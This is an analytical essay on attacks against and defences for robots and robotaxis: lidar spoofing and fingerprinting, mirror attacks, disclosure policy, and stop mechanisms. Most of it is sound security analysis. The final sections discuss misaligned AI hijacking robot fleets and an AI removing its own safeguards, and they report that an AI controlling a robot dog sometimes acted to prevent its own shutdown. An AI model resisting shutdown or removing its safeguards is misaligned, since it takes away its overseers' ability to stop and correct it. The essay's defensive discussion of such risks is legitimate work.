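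Sato and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack that sent so many pulses that some pairs had the right gap by chance. It removed at least 96% of the points in the targeted part of the view on all three commercial lidars they tested. In the team's road test at 60 km/h, against a lidar with fingerprinting, the software always detected the pedestrian at 50 to 70 metres without the attack and never with it. The attack was less reliable closer to the car, but the team blamed this mainly on its own equipment, so fingerprinting may have contributed little to the drop.

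A more complicated fingerprint would need more laser pulses. Doubling the number of pulses would double the laser power, which could harm people's eyes, and a lidar that uses more of its power for authentication can't measure as far.

*From Lab to Road* (Suzuki, Sato and colleagues, 2025), by the same research group at Keio University in Japan, presents a way to detect these attacks. Nagata and colleagues describe the method as an analysis of the lidar's raw signal, which commercial lidars don't usually make available. Detection also has the same limitation as with a tarp, because knowing that an echo is false doesn't recover the real one.

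A flooded lidar usually still receives real echoes, but they are weaker than the attacker's pulses. In April 2026 the group's paper *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* reported a way to recover them. The method relies on modern lidars firing several beams at once. The attacker's light spreads over the whole sensor and adds the same pattern to every receiver, but real echoes arrive at different times, depending on what each beam hit. A neural network trained on simulated attacks learned to identify and remove the shared pattern.

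In tests with a real jammer, this method recovered 92% of the hidden vehicles when the lidar was stationary and 73% when it was moving at up to about 30 km/h. The method needed a specially built lidar that outputs its raw signal, and the researchers measured its speed on a top-end graphics card. They used an existing jamming method rather than one designed to defeat the network.

The newest step is a lidar chip. Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, published in October, add a second random feature to each pair of pulses: the ratio of their strengths. The chip is designed to accept an echo only if

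|measured gap − sent gap| ≤ *τ* and |measured ratio − sent ratio| ≤ *ε*,

where *τ* and *ε* are small tolerances. Distance weakens both pulses by the same factor, so the ratio survives the trip. This also avoids the problem with longer fingerprints, because the lidar still sends only two pulses.

Suppose a false pair has a 5% chance of matching the gap, and the attacker gets 100 independent tries. The chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If only one in ten of the pairs that match the gap also has the right ratio, the chance falls to 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Checking the ratio too helps a lot, but an attacker with more tries could still get through.

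The team tested the design indoors, with a pedestrian 40 metres away. Under attack, 73% of the measurements were correct with the new fingerprint and none were correct without it. But the researchers used only the original flooding attack, not the 2025 adaptive attack that they cite as the reason gap-only fingerprints aren't enough. They assume an attacker may know how the defence works but can't predict its random values, yet they didn't test the chip against such an attacker.

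The chip also did not check the fingerprints itself. Nonaka and colleagues scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and checked the recordings afterwards. They acknowledge this, and add that an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require a different defence.

The result is still encouraging, because Sato and colleagues found that at least 95% of a pedestrian's points apparently had to disappear before the software missed the person completely. They tested a different lidar, but keeping 73% of the points would probably be more than enough to prevent this. The chip also uses less power per channel than the earlier designs its makers compare it with. The main cost would be replacing sensors, because a software update can't add the new circuits to an old lidar.

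### Checking whether the data make sense

Fingerprinting doesn't help against mirrors, because a mirror returns the lidar's own pulses. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes researchers behind the original mirror attack, presents software that looks for signs of a reflection instead. Every false point must lie in a direction that passes through the mirror, which is opaque, so the lidar can't really be measuring anything behind it. The false object also looks unusually dark, because the light loses strength each time it bounces off the mirror.

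The software removed 96.3% of the false points in nine recordings of the original attack and wrongly removed 483 of 22.9 million other points. Two published defences against laser attacks missed all 191 false objects in those recordings, so a defence that works against one kind of deception may fail against another.

In a driving simulator, the undefended car stopped for the false object in all 20 attack drives, while the car with MirrorGuard never did. The undefended car's stops all lasted less than two seconds, so this attack is a poor way to keep a robotaxi off the road. The stops were still dangerous, because in all five trials with another car following, that car hit the stopped one.

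Bouferroum and colleagues considered attackers who know MirrorGuard's whole design. In simulation, making the false object about twice as bright cut the share of its points that MirrorGuard removed from 98.7% to 81.6%, but the car still didn't stop in any of ten drives. They tested this in a simulator and by editing recordings, not with new mirrors on a road. MirrorGuard also doesn't cover moving mirrors or mirrors that hide a real object, and researchers have demonstrated both kinds of attack.

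A laser can mislead software that locates a robot by lidar, but it can't affect the robot's wheel counters or inertial units. Nagata and colleagues' system compares the direction and speed of travel calculated from the lidar with those from these motion sensors. If they differ too much, the robot ignores the lidar's position and relies on its motion sensors until the attack ends, then restarts the lidar software. The system detected false positions with more than 90% accuracy using only standard sensors.

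A robot can navigate by motion sensors alone only for a while, because their errors accumulate. If the error grows by 1% of the distance travelled (an illustrative rate), a car with a margin of 0.29 metres in its lane reaches that limit after 29 metres. That is enough distance to slow down and perhaps stop, but not to finish a trip.

### The price of ignoring suspicious signals

The more readily a robot ignores suspicious signals, the harder it is to fool, but the more real hazards it will miss. MirrorGuard keeps this risk low but doesn't eliminate it. It holds back points that might be reflections until it has seen a few more scans, so they reach the driving software after 0.73 seconds instead of 0.13. A car at 20 km/h travels about 3.3 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds. When a pedestrian stood next to the false object in simulation, the software also removed up to 7.2% of the pedestrian's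 points. That loss is probably harmless. The delay matters more, because the points held back could belong to a real person.

Attacks are also much rarer than real hazards. Suppose a fleet meets 100 false objects and a million real hazards a year. A filter that removes every false object but also hides one real hazard in 100,000 would prevent 100 needless stops and hide ten real hazards. If an injury is 10,000 times as bad as a short delay, one injury from those ten hazards would outweigh all the stops prevented.

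MirrorGuard removed nothing in 4,844 simulated scans without an attack, and it removed no object-height points from the car's path in two recordings of ordinary city traffic. But those recordings contain only 459 scans, less than a minute of driving at ten scans a second. A fleet operator would need far more driving data to rule out an error rate of one in 100,000.

Sato and colleagues suggest that robots should slow down when they are unsure whether to believe a signal, as human drivers should. This is a form of degraded operation, in which the robot keeps working with reduced ability. Slowing down protects a pedestrian who turns out to be real, but the attacker still causes some delay.

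### Power and connectivity

The simplest protection against a flat battery is to recharge earlier. A robot should keep at least

energy to reach a charger + power used while waiting × longest likely delay.

If a stationary robotaxi draws 3 kilowatts, the illustrative figure used earlier, a six-hour delay uses 18 kilowatt-hours, or 22.5% of an 80-kilowatt-hour battery. Keeping that much charge in reserve means the company must charge its cars more often and can offer fewer rides. With that reserve, the Waymos that ran out of charge on the Fourth of July probably wouldn't have needed a tow, but they would still have been stuck in traffic.

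A delivery robot has less battery life to spare. If its battery lasts two and a half hours, blocking it for 15 minutes uses at most 10% of the charge, and probably much less, because the motors aren't turning.

A second mobile network helps when one phone company has a fault or poor coverage. It helps less in a blackout, which can disable both networks, or against a jammer that covers both. Both networks also connect the robots to the same servers and staff. In San Francisco, where the main problem was too many requests for too few staff, a second network might only have lengthened the queue.

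The ability to leave the road without remote help is more useful, because it works whatever has broken the connection. Waymo and Zoox say their cars can do this, but they gave Senator Markey descriptions of their designs without test results. Waymo's fix after the blackout also makes its cars less dependent on remote staff.

Stopping in the lane is simple to program, but pulling over is harder because the car has to find a gap, change lanes and avoid blocking places such as a fire station, all on its own.

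### Locks, alarms and getting up again

Locks on a delivery robot protect the food and can also cover its charging port and service connections. They mostly delay a thief, who can take the whole robot away and open it later. They don't protect against flaws that someone can exploit over Bluetooth or the internet.

A tamper alarm uses motion sensors to detect when somebody lifts, tilts or strikes the robot. It can alert the operator immediately, whether or not it deters the culprit. As with filtering sensor data, making the alarm less sensitive reduces false alarms from kerbs but makes it more likely to miss a gentle push.

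Making a robot hard to tip over is cheaper than teaching it to get up. A stationary robot falls once it leans past an angle *θ*, where

tan *θ* = half its width / height of its centre of mass.

A robot 50 cm wide with its centre of mass 25 cm above the ground can lean 45 degrees before it tips over. With its centre of mass 40 cm up, it can lean only 32 degrees. Putting the battery at the bottom lowers the centre of mass and makes the robot harder to topple, though a determined adult can still push over a small one.

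Many robot dogs and some humanoids can get up by themselves because they already have legs. A box-shaped robot on wheels would need an arm or lever, which adds weight and could hurt someone standing close by. Again for illustration, if that mechanism cost $500 and each rescue cost $20, it would pay for itself only after 25 falls. It also wouldn't stop the same person from kicking the robot over again.

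### A person standing in the way

Sensor defences correct false information, and backups replace something the robot has lost, such as power or a connection. Neither helps when a person stands in front of a robot, because its sensors are working and the person is really there.

Better perception, which helps with a bag in the road, only makes the robot more certain that it must stop for a person.

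Software can help a robot go around a person blocking it, take another route or call its operator. These responses work when the person isn't paying attention or there is plenty of room. On a narrow sidewalk, a person who wants to block the robot can step sideways whenever it does. The robot could then get past only by pushing the person or threatening to, and a delivery company can't let it do either.

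## When keeping a weakness secret helps

Most people know that a robot stops for a person in its way, so its maker has no reason to keep that secret. Fewer people know about flaws in its software or sensors, and a maker that can't repair one quickly may prefer to say nothing. Security specialists usually call this secrecy a mistake, but the theory behind their slogan, "no security through obscurity", allows some exceptions.

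### What Kerckhoffs's principle forbids

The idea goes back to *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), in which the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. One was that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. He was referring to its tables, code books and machines. The key, which the correspondents could change whenever they liked, still had to stay secret. He reasoned that an army has to give its code book to many people and might lose a copy in any battle.

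A robot on sale is much like that code book, because anyone can buy the robot and take it apart. Unitree's encryption keys, identical in every G1, failed for this reason.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system's security must not depend on keeping its design secret. A maker can still keep a robot's design private as an extra layer of protection, as long as the robot would remain secure if the design leaked. Kerckhoffs himself went further, urging the French army to give up secret cipher methods altogether and adopt one that its schools could teach openly and its neighbours could copy. One of his reasons was that officers who had learned to break ciphers would make fewer blunders with their own.

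Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), also assumed that the enemy knows the system. He called this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, but realistic in the long run, because a designer has to expect the enemy to find out eventually. He noted that an attacker who doesn't know the design can treat it as part of the key. If an attacker doesn't know which of eight lidar models a robot carries, they have log₂ 8 = 3 more bits to guess, which takes at most eight times as many attempts. A random 128-bit key multiplies the number of attempts by about 3 × 10³⁸.

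### Whether secrecy slows attackers more than defenders

The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), argued that under ideal conditions openness makes no difference. After *t* hours of testing and repair, the chance that the next test exposes a flaw in a large program is roughly

*K* / *t*,

where *K* depends on how good the program was to begin with. Now suppose that closing the design makes every flaw *λ* times harder to find. If this affects only attackers, their chance falls to *K* / (*λt*). But if the testers had the same difficulty, their *t* hours were worth only *t* / *λ*, and the attackers' chance is

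*K* / (*λ* × *t* / *λ*) = *K* / *t*,

the same as before. Some readers took this to mean that open systems are never better. Anderson's later restatement, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, rejects that reading: the theorem is meant to direct attention to whatever makes a particular case less than ideal.

Robots differ from the ideal case in at least one way that favours secrecy. Anderson expected tens of thousands of outside testers to outweigh a company's own staff, who can see the source code. A robot that has sold a few thousand units has far fewer outside testers, so insiders, whom secrecy doesn't hinder, may do most of the testing. Secrecy then helps only if the maker does test, and the security audits give reason to doubt that many do.

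A system with a great many rare flaws favours attackers whether it is open or closed. In Anderson's extreme example, a program has a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only one, which takes about 1,000 hours to find. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so the chance that the defender has already repaired the one the attacker finds is about 0.1%.

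*The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) argues more firmly against secrecy. It uses game theory to model hackers who choose which system to examine. Examining a closed system costs extra, so closed systems attract mainly hackers who expect a large reward. For example, suppose that a flaw is worth 10 to a criminal and 2 to an honest researcher, each has a 50% chance of finding it first, and examining the system costs 3. The criminal expects to gain 5 − 3 = 2 and goes ahead, while the researcher expects to lose 3 − 1 = 2 and looks elsewhere. The paper proves that, with enough hackers, criminals are more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

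The proof assumes that criminals tend to gain more than researchers. That is plausible for criminals who steal video from thousands of robots, but less so for those who stop robots, since nobody earns money from a stalled delivery robot. Unitree paid one researcher $5,000 for reporting flaws, which is probably more than most people could make by stopping robots. The model also leaves out what happens after someone finds a flaw, including whether anyone repairs it.

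### How attackers learn about robots

Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises a 2004 model by the law professor Peter Swire, which weighs how much disclosing a weakness would help attackers against how much it would help defenders. Secrecy makes sense when disclosure would mainly help attackers, as armies assume it does. Open-source programmers favour disclosure because they assume it mainly helps defenders. The choice is harder when disclosure would help both.

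Secrecy works best when attackers get one try, learn little from it and can't tell others. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001), an earlier draft, illustrates this with a pit covered in leaves. The pit may well catch the first trespasser, but the next one will know where it is if the first survives or has friends watching. A defender who keeps moving the pit can make every attack resemble a first attack.

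Most of these conditions are missing for robots on the street. The pit is a hidden defence that hurts an attacker who takes a wrong step. A hidden weakness carries no such risk, so a person who tries something on a delivery robot and fails can try again on the next one. They see immediately whether it worked, and they can post a video. Robots in a fleet run the same software, so a method that stops one will probably stop the others.

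Defenders can sometimes change the detail they are keeping secret, so that what an attacker has already learned no longer helps. A lidar that varies its pulses at random does this many times a second, and its maker can publish the design because the random values serve as a secret key.

Three kinds of weakness come out quite differently on these conditions:

| Weakness | Tries an attacker gets | What others can learn | How fast defenders can change | What secrecy is worth |
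|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible in any video, such as stopping for a cone | One for every robot that passes | Everything, from one clip | Weeks to years, if at all | Almost nothing |
| A flaw in shared software | Unlimited, in private, on a robot they own | Little, until someone publishes a tool | Days to months, if the maker tries | A lot while the maker is working on a repair, much less afterwards |
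| A physical limit of a sensor | Unlimited on a sensor they own, few on a passing vehicle | The physics from a textbook, but not the details for a product | Often years, because it may need new hardware | Possibly years of delay, if the details are hard to work out |

A first attack with the cone is likely to succeed and takes no skill. A first attack on a sensor's physical limit is less likely to succeed, because an attacker may know that bright light blinds cameras without knowing how a particular robotaxi will react. According to CITP Blog's *Security by Obscurity*, Swire's point is that secrecy helps little when attackers can easily test a system, and more when testing is difficult or impossible. A hobbyist can buy a G1 but not a Waymo robotaxi, so secrets about the robotaxi should last longer.

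Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) called Swire's model only semi-mathematical because it ranks its factors as high or low without putting numbers on them. Aitel (2004), from the security firm Immunity, objected that people notice when someone steals their chair but may not notice when someone hacks their computer. Attacks on robots fall somewhere between these cases. An operator will notice that a robot has stopped but may record a deliberate lidar shutdown as an ordinary fault, in which case the attacker would learn more from the attack than the defender.

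### Secrecy against people without training

In *Gaming security by obscurity*, Dusko Pavlovic (2011) partly defends obscurity. His simplest example is a child-proof lock, which has no key and works only because a toddler can't figure out the mechanism. DVD copy protection was similar. Every disc had to contain the key that unlocked it, so the protection depended on people not knowing where to look. This stopped most users until someone worked it out and shared software that unlocked the discs.

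According to Pavlovic, security theory wrongly treats attackers as programmers who will find any attack that exists. He proposed measuring how hard an attack is to *invent*, as opposed to how hard it is to run. For a system *S* and an attack *A*, he looks at the shortest programs that could turn a description of *S* into *A*, and defines the logical distance

*D*(*S*, *A*) = the running time of the fastest of these shortest programs.

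A system would be secure if its distance to every attack were large. Nobody can readily calculate this distance for a real robot, and Pavlovic left much of the theory for later work, but the idea fits the difference between what specialists and hobbyists can do. The distance protects a robot only until somebody works out the attack. After Makris and Finisterre published working code for the Unitree flaw, a hobbyist no longer had to devise an attack to exploit it.

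Pavlovic also wanted defenders to study their attackers. Although an attacker needs only one weak point to get in, a defender can then catch them from a single telltale sign. Secrecy can help a robot operator do this. Swire noted that a hidden camera, unlike a pit, stays hidden when it records an intruder. An operator could similarly keep secret exactly which movements trigger a tamper alarm, or which log patterns lead to an investigation. Kerckhoffs's principle permits this extra layer of secrecy, provided that the robot has other protection if the details leak.

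### What silence and publication cost

A simple model shows when secrecy helps. Suppose someone discovers a weakness in a robot that will stay in service for 36 months. Attackers would find the weakness on their own after 3 months, and a repair takes 6 months. Each month in which attackers know about the weakness and can still use it causes an amount of harm *a*. These numbers are illustrative.

- *Secrecy without repair.* Attackers exploit the weakness from month 3 to month 36, which costs 33*a*.
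- *Immediate publication.* Attackers know at once, but the maker finishes the repair after 6 months, so the cost is 6*a*.
- *Coordinated disclosure.* The finder tells only the maker, which starts work immediately. Attackers can use the weakness from month 3 to month 6, at a cost of 3*a*.

More generally, if the robot's remaining life is *T*, discovery by attackers takes *D* and repair takes *R*, the three costs are (*T* − *D*)*a*, *Ra* and (*R* − *D*)*a*, with anything below zero counted as zero. The results change considerably when discovery takes years:

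| Time until attackers find the weakness | Secrecy without repair | Immediate publication | Coordinated disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 33*a* | 6*a* | 3*a* |
| 30 months | 6*a* | 6*a* | 0 |
| More than 36 months | 0 | 6*a* | 0 |

Keeping a weakness secret is better than publishing it immediately only if attackers need more than 30 months. It is never better than coordinated disclosure, as long as the maker repairs the weakness.

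If no repair is possible, the harm is 36*a* with publication and 33*a* with secrecy. The difference is small because attackers were going to find the weakness soon anyway. If they needed 30 months, secrecy would reduce the harm to 6*a*, and the case for it would be much stronger. Swire reached the same conclusion without numbers, arguing that openness about a flaw nobody can fix helps only the attackers. But "no repair" may apply only to robots already on the street. Publication could still lead designers to choose a different sensor for the next model, a benefit that falls outside the 36 months.

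Coordinated disclosure depends heavily on the maker. If the maker ignores a private report and the finder never publishes, the harm goes back up to 33*a*. A private report with no deadline is therefore expected to do less harm than immediate publication only if the maker is more than 90% likely to act on it. Anderson described one maker that spent all nine months of its notice arguing about which department was to blame. In the model, a maker that starts its six-month repair only after nine months finishes in month 15, and the harm is 12*a*. With a three-month deadline, the same maker would finish in month 9, and the harm would be 6*a*. This is no worse than immediate publication, because attackers would have found the weakness after three months anyway.

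The model's most doubtful assumption is that abuse is equally bad however attackers learn of a weakness. Publication tells everyone, while attackers who discover a weakness themselves may keep it within a small group. If abuse before publication did only a tenth as much harm, total harm would be 3.3*a* under secrecy, compared with 6*a* under immediate publication. Coordinated disclosure would still be the best choice, at 0.3*a*. But publication also lets owners protect themselves while they wait, which would reduce the harm it causes.

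AI is probably shortening the time attackers need to find flaws. Park and Park describe AI tools that let more people find them, and a growing backlog because developers can't repair them as quickly. If discovery takes one month instead of three, the harm is 35*a* under secrecy and 5*a* under coordinated disclosure, which then has little advantage over immediate publication. A disclosure deadline that was reasonable five years ago may now be too long.

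### Publishing attack research

Researchers who publish attacks argue that few flaws would get fixed otherwise. Park and Park quote the security writer Bruce Schneier, who recalled that software companies used to deny flaws and leave them unfixed until researchers began to publish them routinely. Anderson found that makers of security products often kept quiet until something like television coverage forced them to act. Publication also helps other researchers. The team behind the newest lidar chip, for instance, was responding to a published attack that defeated simpler pulse fingerprints.

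Kerckhoffs faced the same question in 1883, when he explained how to break ciphers that French officers were still learning. He wrote that he didn't think this made him a bad citizen, because France's enemies could easily have exploited the weaknesses one day.

The argument against publishing a weakness is that a paper can serve as instructions for hobbyists. This matters more for robots than for most software, because some fixes need new hardware and a failure can hurt people on the street.

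Researchers can publish a weakness but withhold some of the details. Wang and colleagues tested stickers on traffic signs against four commercial cars and described their methods and results, but didn't say which brands they tested, giving anonymity as the reason. They highlight five large brands in their paper and say the cars came from four of them, so an attacker has only a few candidates to try and could rent the cars. Withholding the names therefore provides modest protection at best. It also means that drivers of the car that missed the stickered stop signs can't find out that they own one, and other researchers can't easily check whether the manufacturer has fixed the weakness.

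Withholding the brands still seems reasonable, because the manufacturers already knew and a driver could do little with the information except watch for stop signs, which drivers should do anyway. Withholding a robotaxi company's name would be harder to defend, because passengers can't take over the driving but could choose another company.

Swire's comparison works better when applied to individual details than to whole papers. Robot owners need to know that every unit shares one Bluetooth key so that they can switch Bluetooth off, but they don't need the key itself, and the maker already has it. Working attack code is a harder case because other researchers can use it to check whether an update fixes the flaw. That is a good reason to share it with them privately and delay general release until most robots have the update.

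### Keeping weaknesses from regulators

A company that hides a weakness from the public may also be hiding it from a regulator that could order a repair. In the model, an order that makes a reluctant company start repairs at once reduces the cost from 33*a* to 3*a*. A confidential report to the regulator gives attackers very little help, so the usual security argument for silence hardly applies there.

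Swire called this the accountability effect of openness. He expected companies with monopoly power, and government agencies, to keep more secret than is good for society. In 2001 the US Congress was considering a bill that would have exempted computer-security information from freedom-of-information requests, to encourage companies to share it. Swire thought the bill probably didn't do enough to make suppliers of weak security improve.

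Companies have some reason to be wary of reporting flaws to a regulator. It can leak what it receives, and public-records laws may force it to release the information. Governments also sometimes want to use a flaw themselves. Anderson wrote that the US government preferred to hear about weaknesses in some products first, so that police or intelligence agencies could exploit them for a while, and encouraged makers to repair them only once outsiders had begun exploiting them too. A safety regulator should therefore be separate from agencies that might want to stop or hijack the robots, and should be able to keep technical details confidential until a repair is ready.

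Companies can also cite security to justify secrecy that serves other purposes. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* describes a later article by Swire that separates secrecy meant to keep out attackers from secrecy meant to stay ahead of competitors. A robotaxi company may have both motives for hiding how many people it employs to help its cars. But Waymo declined to give San Francisco's supervisors its ratio of remote staff to vehicles, which could have helped them judge whether the next blackout would overwhelm those staff again.

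## Should people rely on robots being easy to stop?

A company usually hides a weakness to keep its robots running. Someone worried about dangerous robots might want the weakness to remain for the opposite reason, so that people could stop the machines if they had to. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some robots will become dangerous, because they malfunction, because somebody misuses or hijacks them, or because a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals its makers never intended) controls them.
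2. Robots depend on sensors, batteries and network links, so ordinary people can stop them.
3. This will still be true when people need it.
4. The weakness is therefore worth keeping, and perhaps worth hiding.

Few people seem to have defended the whole argument in print, but parts of it appear in informal writing. Commenters under *How to Survive a Robot Uprising* (Schneier, 2006) suggested that hostile robots' batteries would last seven or eight hours at most, and that their energy supply might have a weak point. The entertainment site BroBible (2021) said that bystanders could easily disable a police robot dog. An essay in the newsletter Understanding AI argued more carefully that an AI would still need people, because few if any robots can repair power lines or fibre-optic cables.

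### How robots might become dangerous

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, describes threats of very different sizes. A criminal might use a hijacked household robot to intimidate someone, while a hostile state or a misaligned AI might take over many robots at once and attack a port or an oil refinery. Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots could be one software update away from serving an adversary.

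The largest of these scenarios are hypothetical, but researchers have already described a flaw that let them take the first step, taking over any Unitree G1 connected to the internet.

Vermeer and colleagues want robots that withstand damage and glitches, resist tampering, and obey only authorised people. They don't suggest leaving robots weak as a precaution. They say a malfunctioning robot should shut down safely, avoiding people first and critical infrastructure second, then going somewhere it can wait for repair. In their port scenario, hijacked vehicles also block highways to keep emergency services out. Being easy to stop would be no protection there, because a stopped vehicle blocks a road at least as well as a moving one.

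### A hijacked robot may not stop for people

The simplest ways to stop a robot, such as standing in front of it or surrounding it with cones, work because its software makes it stop for obstacles. Someone who takes over the software can turn that behavior off.

A cautious robot stops when *p* > *S* / *H*, where *H* is the weight given to injuries. A hijacker who doesn't care about injuries in effect sets *H* to zero, so no value of *p* is high enough to make the robot stop. People who have learned that robotaxis always yield might step in front of a hijacked one and be killed.

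A robot's physical limits are more dependable, because a hijacker can't add a larger battery or another radar remotely. A delivery robot that can't get up by itself will stay down no matter who controls it. But someone has to get close enough to tip it over, and a car is too heavy for one person to tip.

Batteries run down too slowly to prevent an attack. Even a delivery robot can travel for miles before its charge runs out. Flat batteries might end a long campaign by hostile robots, but the first attack could be over in minutes.

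The operators it is most important to stop also have the most reason to protect their robots against interference, as drone makers in Ukraine have done. Suppose that 100 robots become dangerous in a year, 80 because they malfunction and 20 because a hostile operator controls them. If bystanders can stop half of the malfunctioning robots but only 5% of the hostile ones, they stop 40 malfunctioning robots and one hostile robot. Vulnerability to interference would therefore help mainly with malfunctions. Makers also want malfunctioning robots to stop, so they would have little reason to refuse to fit a stop button.

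### Whether the weakness would last

Robot makers remove weaknesses for ordinary commercial reasons. A robot that can clean its sensors copes better with mud, whether it was splashed up from a puddle or thrown by a person. Waymo changed its software so that a blackout would be less likely to strand its cars, which also makes it harder to stall them by causing a blackout. A government that wanted to preserve such weaknesses would have to stop companies from making their robots more reliable.

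Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research lab for robot safety, say that in the longer term an AI with physical access to its own hardware might remove its safeguards, and robots might build and maintain other robots. They add that shutting down a fleet could mean visiting many warehouses, hospitals and homes. If reaching each robot took 15 minutes, including travel, 100 people working without a break would need 25 hours for 10,000 robots. Using a permanent network link would be faster, but they warn that such a link creates security and privacy risks.

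One argument for relying on robots being easy to stop is that even imperfect ways of stopping them give people more time to respond. Large fleets need charging, repairs and networks, and people run all of these. If depot staff disconnected the chargers, delivery robots would run out of power the same day.

This is a good reply, but it depends on people in organisations, not bystanders. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* argues that individuals would offer almost no resistance to an AI that had already defeated governments and militaries. If those institutions were still working, they could use better tools than a bystander has. People might also be an unreliable barrier. A reader of the Understanding AI essay objected that many people can be led to believe falsehoods and act on them, so an AI might persuade technicians to keep the chargers on.

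Keeping people in charge of power and repairs still seems worthwhile, and it doesn't require anyone to leave robots' cameras easy to blind.

Hiding the weakness would undermine the argument for having it. Ordinary people can use a weakness only if they know about it, and then a hostile operator would know too. A small group, such as the police, might keep it secret for longer, but an attacker who discovered it could use it just as freely. If only the police are meant to stop the robot, its maker might as well give them a stop function that checks who is using it.

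### What it costs in the meantime

A weakness doesn't distinguish a dangerous robot from one carrying medicine. Suppose that *d* robots become dangerous each year, that bystanders have a chance *q* of stopping each one before it causes an injury, and that people needlessly stop *n* harmless robots. Keeping the weakness is worthwhile only if

*d* × *q* × *H* > *n* × *S*.

As before, suppose that an injury (*H*) is 10,000 times as bad as a short delay (*S*). If there are 10,000 needless stops a year and *q* is 10%, at least ten robots a year must become dangerous for the weakness to prevent as much harm as it causes.

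Suppose the robots also have a deliberate stop function that halts 90% of the dangerous ones. The weakness can help only with the remaining 10%, so the break-even point rises to 100 dangerous robots a year. Some needless stops also do serious harm, as when a stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance in San Francisco. If one in 10,000 needless stops were as bad as an injury, the break-even point would double to 200.

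Nobody has good figures for *d* or *q*, and a single mass attack could do more harm than many years of delays. But such an attack would probably come from a hostile operator, and bystanders' methods work worst against hostile operators. The calculation supports building a good stop function rather than keeping robots vulnerable to interference.

### Buttons and remote halts

A physical emergency button is the simplest way to stop a robot deliberately. It works without a network, and anyone within reach can press it. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* recommends a physical emergency brake as one of several safety layers that don't depend on the AI being right. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that an AI model controlling a robot dog sometimes acted to prevent its own shutdown, which is a reason to keep such layers independent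 of the AI.

The emergency stop button should therefore act on the motors through separate hardware that the main software can't override. But Makris's audit of Yarbo's robot mowers found that an attacker could re-arm a mower after someone had pressed its emergency stop.

Pranksters can also misuse a stop button that anyone can press. Pressing it takes a second, and the robot then waits for somebody to reset it, much as a robotaxi with a cone on its hood waited for a crew. BroBible's advice about the police robot dog drew partly on a stop control that the maker had fitted. The operator could avoid a trip by checking the robot's cameras and resetting the button remotely, but a hijacker who had taken over the remote link could then reset it too.

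Remote halts let a company stop one robot or a whole fleet, but they can also do the most damage if the wrong person uses them. According to one unconfirmed account of the Wuhan outage, an order from Baidu's engineers stopped at least 100 cars. A company could require two people to approve a fleetwide halt, which would make it harder for one disgruntled employee to misuse the system but would slow the response to an emergency.

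A robot with a remote halt can either keep moving or stop when it loses its network connection. Keeping moving means that anyone who cuts the connection also disables the halt, while stopping means that anyone with a jammer can stop the robot. As a compromise, the robot can keep moving for a limited time. In 30 seconds, a delivery robot at 4 mph travels about 54 metres and a car at 30 mph about 400 metres, so a slow robot can safely have a longer limit.

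### Stops that check who is asking

In a typical authenticated stop, the robot would send a police officer's device a random number, and the device would return it with a digital signature that the robot could check. Replaying a recording of an earlier exchange wouldn't work because the number changes each time. The robot and device don't need to contact a server, so this can work at short range when the mobile network is down.

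Cancelling a stolen device is harder, because an offline robot can't receive a theft report. If 100,000 police officers and firefighters each carried a device and 0.5% lost theirs each year, 500 devices would go missing every year. Requiring a new credential every day would limit what a thief could do, but officers might be unable to renew their credentials during a long outage after an earthquake.

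| Stop | Who can use it | Without a network | How someone could abuse or seize it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical button | Anyone within reach | Still works | A prankster or thief can press it |
| Manual override in a vehicle | Police and firefighters with access and training | Works if the controls are on board | An impostor could stop the vehicle or drive it away |
| Remote halt | Company staff, sometimes at an official's request | No order arrives | An insider or intruder could halt a fleet, or block a halt |
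| Authenticated stop | Holders of an approved device | Can work at short range | A thief could use a stolen device, and a jammer could block a radio request |

An operator who builds hostile robots can leave out all four, just as they can leave out accidental weaknesses. Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that designing for safety works mainly with responsible makers. The advantage of a deliberate stop is clearest when someone remotely hijacks an ordinary robot. A software attack may remove the robot's cautious behavior, but it leaves in place a stop built into separate hardware.

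Vermeer and colleagues also suggest giving robots only the abilities their work requires, so that a hijacked robot can do less harm. A gardening robot, for example, doesn't need to move fast. Another suggestion is to allow software updates only over a cable at an authorised charging station. This would make it harder to hijack robots with a false update, and would probably delay urgent fixes by no more than a day for robots that charge daily.

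They also list the option of making robots respond to radio emitters that signal them to keep away from a site. This could backfire, because a hobbyist with a copy of an emitter could keep delivery robots out of a street unless the robots could verify that the emitter was genuine.

### California's rules for driverless cars

California has gone furthest in giving emergency crews ways to control driverless cars. Its law AB 1777 (FindLaw, 2025), which took effect on 1 July 2026, requires companies to answer a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds and to equip each car with a voice link through which nearby officials can reach a remote operator just as quickly. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it.

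If a car has an override that people at the scene can use, the company must give police and firefighters access to it and train them to use it. In a network failure, the override may be the only one of these methods that still works, but the law doesn't require every car to have one. Heavy trucks are exempt from the rules on voice links and overrides.

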